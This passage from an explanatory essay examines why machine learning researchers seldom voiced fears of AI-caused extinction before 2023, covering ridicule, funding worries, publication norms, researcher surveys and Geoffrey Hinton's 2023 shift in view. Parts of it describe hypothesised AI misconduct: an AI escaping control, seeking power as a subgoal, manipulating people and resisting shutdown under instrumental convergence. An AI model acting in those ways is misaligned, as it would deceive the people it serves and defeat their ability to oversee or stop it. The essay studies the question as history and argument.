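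*Facing AI extinction*, Krueger's article, opens with this scene but runs two questions together. Jean-Pierre laughed at "does not sound good", before Doocy asked whether the fear was crazy. This matters a little because Doocy's first line was a joke and some of the laughter was for him. The Independent reported that several other people in the briefing room chuckled too. Still, Doocy raised the subject twice within about a minute, and got a policy answer to the milder wording and a laugh at the blunt one. No machine learning researchers took part. The exchange is good evidence of how people would have received a researcher who talked about extinction, but no evidence of how many researchers kept quiet because of it.

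Evidence about the profession itself comes from Yampolskiy, who collected insults from published writings. Critics had called concern about AI "Terminator-like fantasies", "crypto-religious" and a "nerd Apocalypse", and the people who held it "AI weenies". These quotations are fairly good evidence that ridicule existed. Yampolskiy also suggested that many AI researchers suffer from "Terminator-aversion", meaning that they equate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood, perhaps subconsciously. This guess is plausible, but he offered no interviews or survey data to support it.

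### AI winters, funding and regulation

The memory of failed promises also discouraged researchers from talking about AGI risk. According to *Facing AI extinction*, several cycles of hype had come to nothing by 2012, and most AI researchers had stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" They had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as autonomous driving. Warning about AGI meant talking about it as something people might build, and after those failures that already sounded like overpromising. A researcher could therefore avoid the subject without ever having considered whether AGI was dangerous.

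Fear of losing funding is more clearly linked to deliberate silence. Under the heading "Keep it Quiet", Yampolskiy listed the argument that public worry could lead to funding cuts, government regulation or another AI winter. He thought developers also feared that a first concession on safety would lead to extra costs, then a moratorium like the one on human cloning, and perhaps a ban.

Yampolskiy had one piece of direct evidence. After an earlier paper on malevolent AI, meaning AI designed to do harm, some senior researchers contacted the people who had written it. They were concerned about how such a publication might affect the future development and funding of AI research. Yampolskiy did not name the researchers, say what happened next, or mention any complaint about the paper's reasoning. Of everything in his catalogue, this comes closest to an actual attempt to discourage someone. A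 doctoral student hoping for a job in one of those researchers' departments would probably take such a message more seriously than a tenured professor might.

Yampolskiy's list of further objections to AI risk also includes the fear of angering important AI researchers, who might then retaliate. This would be an exact example of stigma if a researcher had said it about a real situation, but Yampolskiy doesn't name a speaker or describe a case, so it is very weak evidence.

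But money was available for worried researchers. David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, said in February 2022 that there was "lots of money sloshing around" in AI safety, more than the people in it knew how to spend (Gates (2022), *Interview with David Duvenaud*). The fear therefore makes more sense as concern for the whole field's budget than for researchers' own finances. In many cases that would make their caution tactical, although such caution among senior researchers can still create career problems for their junior colleagues.

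### What researchers could publish

Computer scientists rarely wrote about harm of any kind. In 2018 a group of early-career researchers, the Future of Computing Academy of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that their community viewed its work through "rose-colored glasses". The group's statement, which Critch and Krueger quote at length, compares computing to a medical profession that writes only about the benefits of a treatment and ignores the side effects. The group proposed that peer reviewers require every paper to consider its reasonable broader impacts, both negative and positive.

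This is strong evidence of silence, since anyone can check it against the published papers, but researchers were as silent about privacy and discrimination as about extinction. The norm was to leave out every harm, so it did not single out AGI risk. It still meant that a researcher who wanted to discuss human survival in print had few examples to follow.

Duvenaud, who was worried about AGI, was unusually frank with Gates. He had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI and the distant future, and also perhaps 400 or 500 hours on safety research. His favourite analogy was that primates had once built something slightly smarter than themselves, after which nothing any monkey did mattered. When asked what he had done about the risk in his own work, he said he was "a little ashamed" of the answer.

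Duvenaud explained that he and his collaborators usually identified a problem and then realised that all they could do was describe it and demonstrate it in a toy world. One such problem concerns machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. If a driver crashes because he was distracted, the machine should not conclude that he wanted to crash. After some thought, the point seemed so obvious that writing it up felt unsatisfying, and they gave up halfway. Almost every time, somebody else later published the same paper and it turned out to be a valuable contribution, and Duvenaud wished he had finished his own.

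Nobody silenced him, but he had adopted the field's sense of what makes a result worth publishing and applied it to himself before any referee could. He said status was probably his main motive for working, and he thought some people stayed out of AI safety just because it was so obscure. Obscurity is milder than disgrace, and other parts of the interview are also evidence against a strong stigma by that date. He said his colleagues had certainly heard of AI safety and the subject was entering the mainstream, but he complained that people were deliberately confusing it with tamer problems, such as making a robot nanny that will not hurt a child.

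The interview was also anonymous when he gave it. He and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, later allowed Gates to publish their transcripts under their names. The other nine in the first batch were still anonymous when this was announced. But Gates had offered everyone anonymity, so their anonymity doesn't show that they were afraid.

### Warnings from outsiders

Krueger's main explanation in *Facing AI extinction* is that worries about AI resurfaced outside the research community, and researchers "were too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant". In his experience, the researchers were often the ignorant ones. He described some arguments he thought they had missed. Humans used their cognitive abilities to outcompete other species for resources, driving many extinct, and AI systems could do the same to humans. They could displace humans economically, and politically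 too if they were good at manipulation. Building the systems as tools would not guarantee that people remained in charge. Krueger wrote that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone.

A later survey gives some support to his charge of ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence", a name for Bostrom's argument that machines would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people worried without knowing the vocabulary. The causation could also run the other way, since someone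 who finds the idea silly has no reason to learn its terms. The survey also came out two years after the events of 2023, by which time the subject was much better known.

Researchers' reactions to arguments about AI risk seem to have depended partly on who made them. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a test in which machine learning researchers rated several texts for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. An essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman, addressed to his own colleagues, did well. Reports by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for a charitable grant-maker, ranked lowest. Style and length seem to have mattered as well as reputation, since a piece by Stuart Russell ranked below a talk by Gates, who had far less standing in the field. Gates suspected from the interviews that a person had to be somewhat "in-group"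 to have these conversations at all, and that the relationship between the two people affected openness separately from how persuasive the arguments were.

Andrew Ng's response to the alarm of 2023 shows that the people who had raised it earlier could still affect how it was received. In *Existential risk I don't get it* he recalled that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, none of them a machine learning researcher, had issued the same warning about ten years before. He compared the new fears to old panics that elevators caused brain fever and recorded sound harmed babies. This explains why Ng disbelieved the warnings more than why anyone stayed silent. But a worried researcher who read it would learn that a respected colleague would group their concern with warnings from outside the field and old panics about technology.

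Each camp questioned the other's credentials. Yampolskiy reported the complaint that many safety researchers do not write code, and replied that a person can understand the danger of pandemics without working in a wet lab. He added that most AI experts are not safety experts, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put the emergency exits. Safety researchers also created some of the distance themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the time it takes to write papers as a huge turnoff for those who expect human-level AI soon. Researchers who did not publish where the rest of the field did were less likely to be read by it.

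### Employers

Working for a company that builds AI can keep a person quiet in two ways. An employee may believe in the danger and say nothing in order to protect the company or the job. Or the job may make the danger harder to believe in. Yampolskiy concentrated on the second, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Reputation, funding and stock options, he argued, all depend on the unobstructed development of AI. (A salary is not essential. Yoshua Bengio, a professor, later described how his self-image as someone doing useful work had the same effect.)

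The conflict of interest is real, but it does not show what any particular person believed. Yampolskiy drew comparisons with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe and oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". Whether AI researchers also knew better is disputed. The incentive argument also applies to the other side, since people who raise money for safety research have a reason to think the danger is large.

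First-person evidence from employees before 2023 is scarce, which could mean that loyalty kept them quiet or that they had nothing to confess. Duvenaud, who was often asked why he had not gone into industry, said it was partly because he liked being a bit of a public figure without "feeling like I'm beholden" to a hierarchy above him. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak freely is better evidence, as are the non-disparagement contracts that came to light at OpenAI in 2024. Secrecy can also have a more respectable motive. Critch and Krueger pointed out that researchers might withhold information because they thought it too dangerous to share widely, which is tactical caution even if it also suits an employer.

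### The comparison with climate science

Critch and Krueger cited a 2013 paper by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, which argued that climate scientists may systematically underreport their estimates of risk to avoid seeming alarmist. They also cited a 1992 paper by Taylor and Buttel for the claim that reputational and political forces can even affect which problems scientists choose to study. Climate science has good data, large budgets and broad agreement that the danger is real. If its scientists can still lean towards understatement, machine learning researchers, who have none of these advantages on the subject of extinction, probably can too.

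But the comparison has two weaknesses. Anyone can check climate scientists' projections of temperature and sea level against later measurements to see whether they were too low, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction this way. Also, climate scientists have estimates that they could understate, while most of Gates's interviewees had not thought about the matter enough to have one. The precedent makes it more believable that worried researchers silenced themselves, but it doesn't show how many researchers were worried.

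Yampolskiy also drew on climate change, comparing AI researchers who doubt the risk to people who deny global warming. He likened a sudden leap to superintelligence to a rise of 100 degrees in a week. Brysse and colleagues described experts who took a danger seriously but understated it, whereas Yampolskiy accused experts of not taking the danger seriously.

### Was some of it quality control?

Scientists are supposed to discourage claims that nobody can test. On one view, much of what looks like stigma was researchers applying this ordinary standard, and the people who complained of stigma had failed to meet it.

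Littman made this case in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He had no objection to raising awareness or exploring possibilities, but he compared proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He argued that safety depends on context, which was still "absurdly speculative". He had looked at the research and thought it premature, but he was willing to discuss the subject, both in this interview and in another with Gates seven years later.

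There are good reasons for the standard. Predictions of catastrophe are easy to make, and wrong ones can do harm by frightening the public and diverting money from existing problems. AI researchers had already embarrassed the field with claims that went beyond the evidence, so it had reason to be strict. The risk of extinction is also hard to define and measure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that there was still no scientific way to determine the odds. Researchers state a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of catastrophe, but some of them mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Yampolskiy's own guess is at least 99%. A referee can reasonably ask what such a number measures and how anyone could find out that it was wrong.

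Other critics asked for specifics that researchers could in principle supply. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI supported reducing any risk and was willing to work on it personally, but thought the people behind the extinction statement should specify how extinction could happen. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* proposed checkpoints on the path to extinction that would show when the hypothetical risk had become urgent enough to prioritize. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* questioned whether researchers' guesses about the far future have any value.

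Even people who worry about AGI risk concede many of the reasons for avoiding the subject. *Facing AI extinction* grants that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system will kill everyone. Duvenaud told Gates that people can demonstrate the worth of AI safety work only by argument, and that "people should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments." Critch and Krueger put false alarms first on their list of things that could ruin the discussion.

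The field did not apply its standard of testability evenly, which weakens the defence. The Future of Computing Academy complained that papers routinely extolled the anticipated benefits of computing to society. Many of those benefits were speculative too. The 2009 AAAI panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but it had no experiment to prove that either. A strict rule against untestable claims would have excluded these reassurances as well as the warnings. It would also have allowed the parts of the argument that researchers can test, such as whether a system trained towards one goal will pursue another in new surroundings. The field did allow these, provided that nobody dwelt on extinction.

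Some of the evidence points to quality control and some to stigma. Littman's point about airbags and the request for a specific mechanism are quality control, and Duvenaud's abandoned papers are closer to that than to fear. The insults and the laughter in the briefing room fit stigma, because people can call an argument a "nerd apocalypse" without finding a fault in it. The senior researchers who worried about funding were protecting the field's income rather than its standards. Ignorance fits neither explanation very well, because a researcher who had never heard of instrumental convergence could not have rejected it for lack of rigour or hidden a belief in it.

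## How many researchers were worried, and did they know it of one another?

Unease about AI had spread beyond safety campaigners long before 2023. In 2016, ordinary researchers who published at machine learning conferences gave a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. Sandle wrote only in November 2026 that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", when reporting on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

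A popular explanation for why worried researchers said so little is that each felt nearly alone. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that many people in the field had been worried in private. Jacob Coxon said much the same about his industry colleagues when he left Anthropic, Common Dreams reported. Outsiders can't check claims about private conversations, but surveys with the right questions can at least count how many researchers were worried.

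### What pluralistic ignorance would look like

Suppose a department has 100 researchers, and 60 of them privately think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but only five ever mention it. The rest can judge only by what they hear in corridors and seminars, so they guess that about 10 colleagues are worried. Each of the 55 silent worriers feels part of a small, slightly odd minority and keeps quiet, which gives everyone else the same false impression. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and it arises here even though nobody has lied and each guess was reasonable given what the person had heard.

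A survey has to ask people both whether they are worried and how many of their colleagues they think are worried, because the first question alone can't show whether the worried people know about one another. In this department the answers would be 60% and about 10%, and the 50-point gap would be the evidence of pluralistic ignorance. If people guessed 60% and still kept quiet, their silence would need another explanation, such as a funder who disliked the subject. If only 10% were worried and everyone guessed 10%, there would be no hidden majority.

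Publishing how many researchers are worried is an easy way to correct pluralistic ignorance, but it would do much less for researchers who already knew their colleagues agreed with them but were afraid of someone else. Delphi studies do something similar, since experts answer in rounds and normally see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts.

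### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The most direct test is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) describe it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. They borrowed the design from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that received wisdom in a field often rests on "what most people think most people think". The preprint (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because they think that the community does not value it and that the work would have trouble getting past review.

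Respondents read about thirty statements and could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree or decline to take a side. After each group of statements, they guessed what percentage of the field would agree by choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). "The field" meant everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the results cover only the 327 who belonged to this group, about 5% of its 6,323 members.

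| Statement | Respondents who agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
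| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Most respondents did not find such a catastrophe plausible, and their average guess of how many of their colleagues did was almost exactly right. This gives little support to the idea of a large hidden majority of worried researchers.

The last two rows make this result more convincing, because they show that the method could detect large false beliefs about colleagues. NLP researchers thought that nearly half of the field believed scaling could solve almost everything, when only about a sixth did, and they greatly underestimated their colleagues' interest in interdisciplinary work. The closest thing to hidden agreement about AGI was on the statement about revolutionary change, where researchers underestimated their colleagues' agreement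 by 16 points. But that statement was about the automation of labour, and someone could agree with it without being worried.

Michael and colleagues concluded that AGI was a known controversy, and added that, thanks to the survey, researchers could now "know that we know" this. They were trying to create common knowledge about AGI less than a year before the extinction statement tried to do the same by collecting signatures.

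None of this rules out stigma. A worried researcher who knew that about a third of the field agreed also knew that about two-thirds did not, and that some of them would be refereeing papers. The survey also had no question about how people would treat a colleague who raised the subject. Someone could have guessed the 36% correctly and still expected to be mocked for bringing it up.

The averages could also hide errors in both directions. Across all the statements, individual guesses missed the true figure by roughly 20 percentage points on average, and people who said they were completely confident were the least accurate, according to the preprint. Part of that error comes from the ranges, because Michael and colleagues counted a guess of 20–40% as 30%. An average of 37% could therefore include some worried people who thought they were almost alone and some unworried people who thought half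 of their colleagues were worried. Separating the guesses of those who found a catastrophe plausible from everyone else's would show whether this was the case, but the published comparison pools them.

People with no idea also tend to guess near the middle, which could have pulled the average up, though probably not by much. If a quarter of the respondents had picked the middle range for this reason, the others would still have guessed about 33% on average.

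### What did the 36% have in mind?

The wording of the catastrophe statement is a bigger problem than the guesses. A disaster could be as bad as nuclear war without killing everyone or involving AGI. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum summary, reports that people's comments interpreted the statement in many different ways, including as a system that launches weapons because it fails in conditions unlike its training. Someone could worry about such a software error without believing in superintelligence.

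Other respondents said that the comparison with all-out nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues inferred that 36% underestimated how many people were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. This is probably right for negative impacts in general, but these responses don't show that 36% was too low for concern about extinction.

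Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who identified as an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). The preprint suggested that these groups might be more pessimistic because technology already harms them disproportionately. If so, some of the 36% were extrapolating from present injustices rather than from Bostrom's arguments about machines that seek resources.

Many of the worried researchers were also optimists. Twenty-three percent of all respondents found a catastrophe plausible and expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world. They may have thought the catastrophe possible but unlikely, or thought the benefits large enough to justify the risk. Someone with either view has a reason other than fear to mention the danger only occasionally.

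The 58% who wanted to prioritise AGI are even weaker evidence of worry, since the statement covered its benefits as well as its risks. People who wanted NLP researchers to build AGI as soon as possible could have agreed with it, and so could people who wanted them to stop. Respondents also used whatever definition of AGI they preferred.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has led the best-known series of surveys. They cover machine learning more broadly and include questions that explicitly mention extinction. Respondents to those questions give only their own estimates, so the answers can measure worry but not pluralistic ignorance.

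In the version that Grace repeated, respondents imagine that high-level machine intelligence exists and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

| Year | Researchers who answered | Response rate | Median probability of "extremely bad" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
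| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

Headlines about the 2023 survey said researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American recounted. That figure was a median, which doesn't show how widely the answers varied. Another question in 2023 asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

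The result also depended on how Grace and her colleagues worded the question, with between 38% and 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The higher figure came from a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, for which the median was 10%. These answers are hard to reconcile, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording should not have so much effect on researchers who have worked out an estimate.

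Estimates of timing were even less stable. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. When respondents were asked instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects and adds that experts have no track record in predicting AGI. In one 2025 survey it cites, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

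Grace argues in defence that the exact figure matters less than that most researchers did not dismiss the danger. "I think this general belief in a non-minuscule risk is much more telling," Grace told New Scientist, in a remark quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. This is a fair reading of the numbers, since no wording of the extinction question brought the median anywhere near zero. But 5% is also a natural answer for someone who has hardly thought about the matter and wants to say "unlikely, but who knows", and most of the researchers Gates interviewed in those years had hardly thought about it.

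As in the NLP survey, many respondents were concerned but still optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

### Who answered?

Most people invited to take each of these surveys did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate the worry. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to estimate by how much. Roughly 40% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried people had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, he calculated, the true share would be about 20%.

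If a share *p* of the field is worried, and worried people are three times as likely to reply, then they make up 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*) of the replies. If that fraction is 40%, *p* is about 18%, which Christiano rounded. This is about half the headline result, but it still means that nearly one researcher in five has a very serious worry.

The same correction would reduce the share of NLP survey respondents who found a catastrophe plausible from 36% to about 16%. Respondents guessed 37%, so they would have overestimated how common the worry was, whereas a hidden majority would mean they had underestimated it. For a majority to have been worried, worried researchers would have to have been only a little more than half as likely to reply as the others. A difference that large is possible, but it is hard to think of a reason for it. The survey covered topics ranging from carbon footprints to author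 anonymity, so people who cared about AGI had no special reason to stay away.

The NLP sample was unrepresentative in other ways. Residents of the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, and residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. More than three-quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow NLP. They may have guessed their colleagues' views well because they saw the arguments about AGI there, while a researcher in Shenzhen or Osaka who never read Twitter might have had much less idea. Respondents were also fairly senior (41% were faculty or senior managers), and junior researchers would have the most to fear from misjudging their colleagues.

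The opposite error is also possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveys of AI researchers may attract respondents who are optimistic about the field's potential. These respondents would expect powerful AI sooner, but it is unclear whether they would fear it more or less.

An event at Harvard University in 2026 shows how much self-selection can affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers asked the audience beforehand a question closely modelled on the 2023 one about extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the conference authors Grace surveyed. Some of the difference must come from two years of rapid progress and small changes in the question, but people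 who spend an evening on existential risk are plainly not a random sample.

### Concern about risk without fear of extinction

In Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which at first seems to show a much larger worried majority. Field emailed 1,090 people in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, so even if all of them agreed, about three-quarters of the other respondents did too.

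But 43% of the same respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have accepted both statements. These views are compatible, because a researcher can think that the field should worry about catastrophic risks and also that people exaggerate them. Someone who held both views would support safety research but decline to sign anything alarming, so an outsider could not distinguish them from a researcher silenced by stigma.

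Forty-two percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field's figures on how many experts knew the safety literature are somewhat inconsistent. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% is probably too low, though most of the experts were still unfamiliar with the idea.

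A team at University College London got very different results by not suggesting any risks. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" represented the profession. They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. One question was "What worries you most about AI?", and people in more than 90 countries answered in their own words. The team tried automated methods on the thousands of replies, then sorted them by hand. Karanam concluded from these replies that researchers were not much concerned about existential threats.

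This contradicts Grace's surveys less than it appears to. People answer an open question with the first worry that comes to mind, whereas they have to consider extinction when a question asks about it. A researcher could sincerely put the probability of extinction at 5% and still name disinformation as their biggest worry, because disinformation is already happening. The open question is the better guide to what researchers would talk about unprompted. By that standard, most of them were not waiting to speak out about extinction, even a year after the extinction statement had made it easier to do so.

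### Did belief move after 2022?

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in the 2023 survey as in 2022 and 2016, although Hinton's departure from Google, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers did expect AI much sooner in 2023 than they had a year earlier. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of every occupation from 2164 to 2116.

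Grace recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, so a change in who answered could have masked a small change of opinion between surveys. A steady median can also hide opinions that moved in opposite directions. Still, there was no mass conversion, despite the impression newspapers might have given in mid-2023. Bengio changed his mind about the danger that year, but the typical conference author apparently gave the same estimate as before. If many more researchers were talking about extinction in 2023, changed estimates of its probability can explain only part of the increase.

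Opinion is harder to follow after that. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025. Work on timing has continued, but forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability don't show how dangerous the forecasters think it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, expected this by 2028.

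The survey results on danger come from different questions, so they can't be compared directly. In the London survey, 54% of researchers thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and only 9% thought that the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the survey two years later, more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want its developers to slow down, and can want that because of jobs or the concentration of power as well as extinction. Some of the difference is probably a real change of mind, since the London team asked its questions before reasoning models appeared and AI has advanced enormously since then, but nobody can say how much without a repeated question.

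## Why did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio speak out in 2023?

Since 2015, reporters have asked Geoffrey Hinton several times when AI will surpass people and whether people could control it. His answers are closer to a repeated survey than any data available for the profession as a whole. There is no similar series of answers from Yoshua Bengio, but in 2023 he described how he had changed his mind in more detail than most scientists ever do. Neither man had spent years hiding a settled fear of AI.

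### What Hinton said before 2023

Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier systems. Google bought their small company for $44 million, and Hinton went to work there at 65.

Raffi Khatchadourian met Geoffrey Hinton at a Royal Society conference in London while reporting *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), his New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he belonged to "the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

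Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, he said, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton was still using the example of the baby in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control a superior intelligence, and said so to a magazine reporter while working for Google. But he saw no reason to hurry, since 2070 was 55 years away.

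Hinton had publicly discussed the danger of an AI takeover before 2023, but had called it remote. In a 2021 speech to graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN quoted when he left Google, he called autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over. He thought a takeover was "a very long way off".

Hinton told the Nobel interviewer that he wished he had worried sooner. He had assumed that the problem of superintelligence could wait, and he thought most people ignore it until it gets close. So he mostly didn't believe the risk was near, and that made him somewhat less interested in it. Ridicule also seems unlikely to have silenced him. He said he was "very good at ignoring what other people say," and most computer scientists had considered neural networks hopeless. In his account, AI journals had practically refused to publish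 work on them.

### Identical copies

Hinton had thought that language models handled language less well than people did, but his view changed in 2022, according to Cade Metz, who interviewed him for The New York Times. Hinton came to think that what was going on inside the models might be "a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

Hinton gave a fuller account in a podcast interview, The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025). He said several things contributed to "a eureka month or two". PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had always treated as a test of real understanding. ChatGPT came out, although he had seen similar systems inside Google a year earlier. He was also trying to run language models on analog hardware, which would use much less energy, and this made him notice what digital hardware does better.

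The advantage lies in how machines share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge as connection strengths, numbers that determine how strongly one artificial neuron affects another, and it learns by changing them. The argument then goes like this:

1. Two digital computers with the same program and the same connection strengths behave identically, so a company can run a thousand exact copies of a network.
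2. Each copy reads a different text and works out how it should change its connections. If copy *k* would change a particular connection by Δ*ₖ*, the copies can pool their results and all apply the average, (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀)/1000.
3. Every copy now benefits from all thousand texts, although it has read only one. The copies are still identical, so they can do it again.
4. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to talk instead. A listener's brain adjusts its own connections, mostly when a word is surprising. Hinton's example was that nobody learns much from hearing "chips" after "fish and", but "cucumber" would make them think.

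Hinton said in 2023 that when one model learns anything, "all the others know it", whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

The difference in speed is enormous. Suppose a network has a trillion connection strengths and each takes up 16 bits. Human speech carries 39 bits per second, so reading them all aloud would take about 13,000 years. This exaggerates the gap, because many of those bits would be redundant, but reading even a hundred-thousandth of them would take more than six weeks.

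Analog hardware would lose this advantage. No two analog devices are exactly alike, so a network learns connection strengths that suit the quirks of its own device and would not work properly on another. Hinton had been looking for a way to make AI more like the brain, and realised that in this respect the brain was worse.

Engineers had been training copies of networks in parallel for about a decade before Hinton changed his mind in 2022 and 2023, so the copies' ability to share what they learned cannot alone explain the change. The resulting systems had also become more capable.

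Hinton also thought that large models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain, because they held more knowledge in fewer connections. In a PBS NewsHour interview that Bennett and Cuevas published on 5 May 2023, he said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and runs on 30 watts. A large model, he said, had about a trillion connections and used something like a megawatt in training, yet it could learn far more than any one person knows. At a conference the same week, he said that a model had a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, MIT Sloan reported. On those rough figures, a model stores about 100,000 times as much per connection as a brain does.

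This step is weaker than the argument about copies. A language model has read far more than any person could, so it may know more without learning more from each page. Andrew Ng had made the same point about translation software in 2015. Hinton's comparison shows that networks can store a great deal of knowledge, but a person may still need fewer examples to learn something.

Hinton used a separate argument, about subgoals, to explain why a machine would try to take control. Somebody who wants to get to the airport creates the subgoal of finding a taxi. An AI system that can create its own subgoals, he told PBS, would soon learn that getting more power helps with almost every task people give it. It could get that power by manipulating people, much as a parent offers a two-year-old a choice between peas and cauliflower and the child doesn't realise it could refuse both. The subgoal argument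 is essentially the one Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* nine years earlier.

### Leaving Google

Hinton told Google in April 2023 that he was resigning, and spoke to Metz that month. The New York Times published the story on 1 May. Metz reported that part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, and that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton had not signed the pause letter or a separate warning from 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI, the learned society whose 2009 panel had doubted such risks. He said he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

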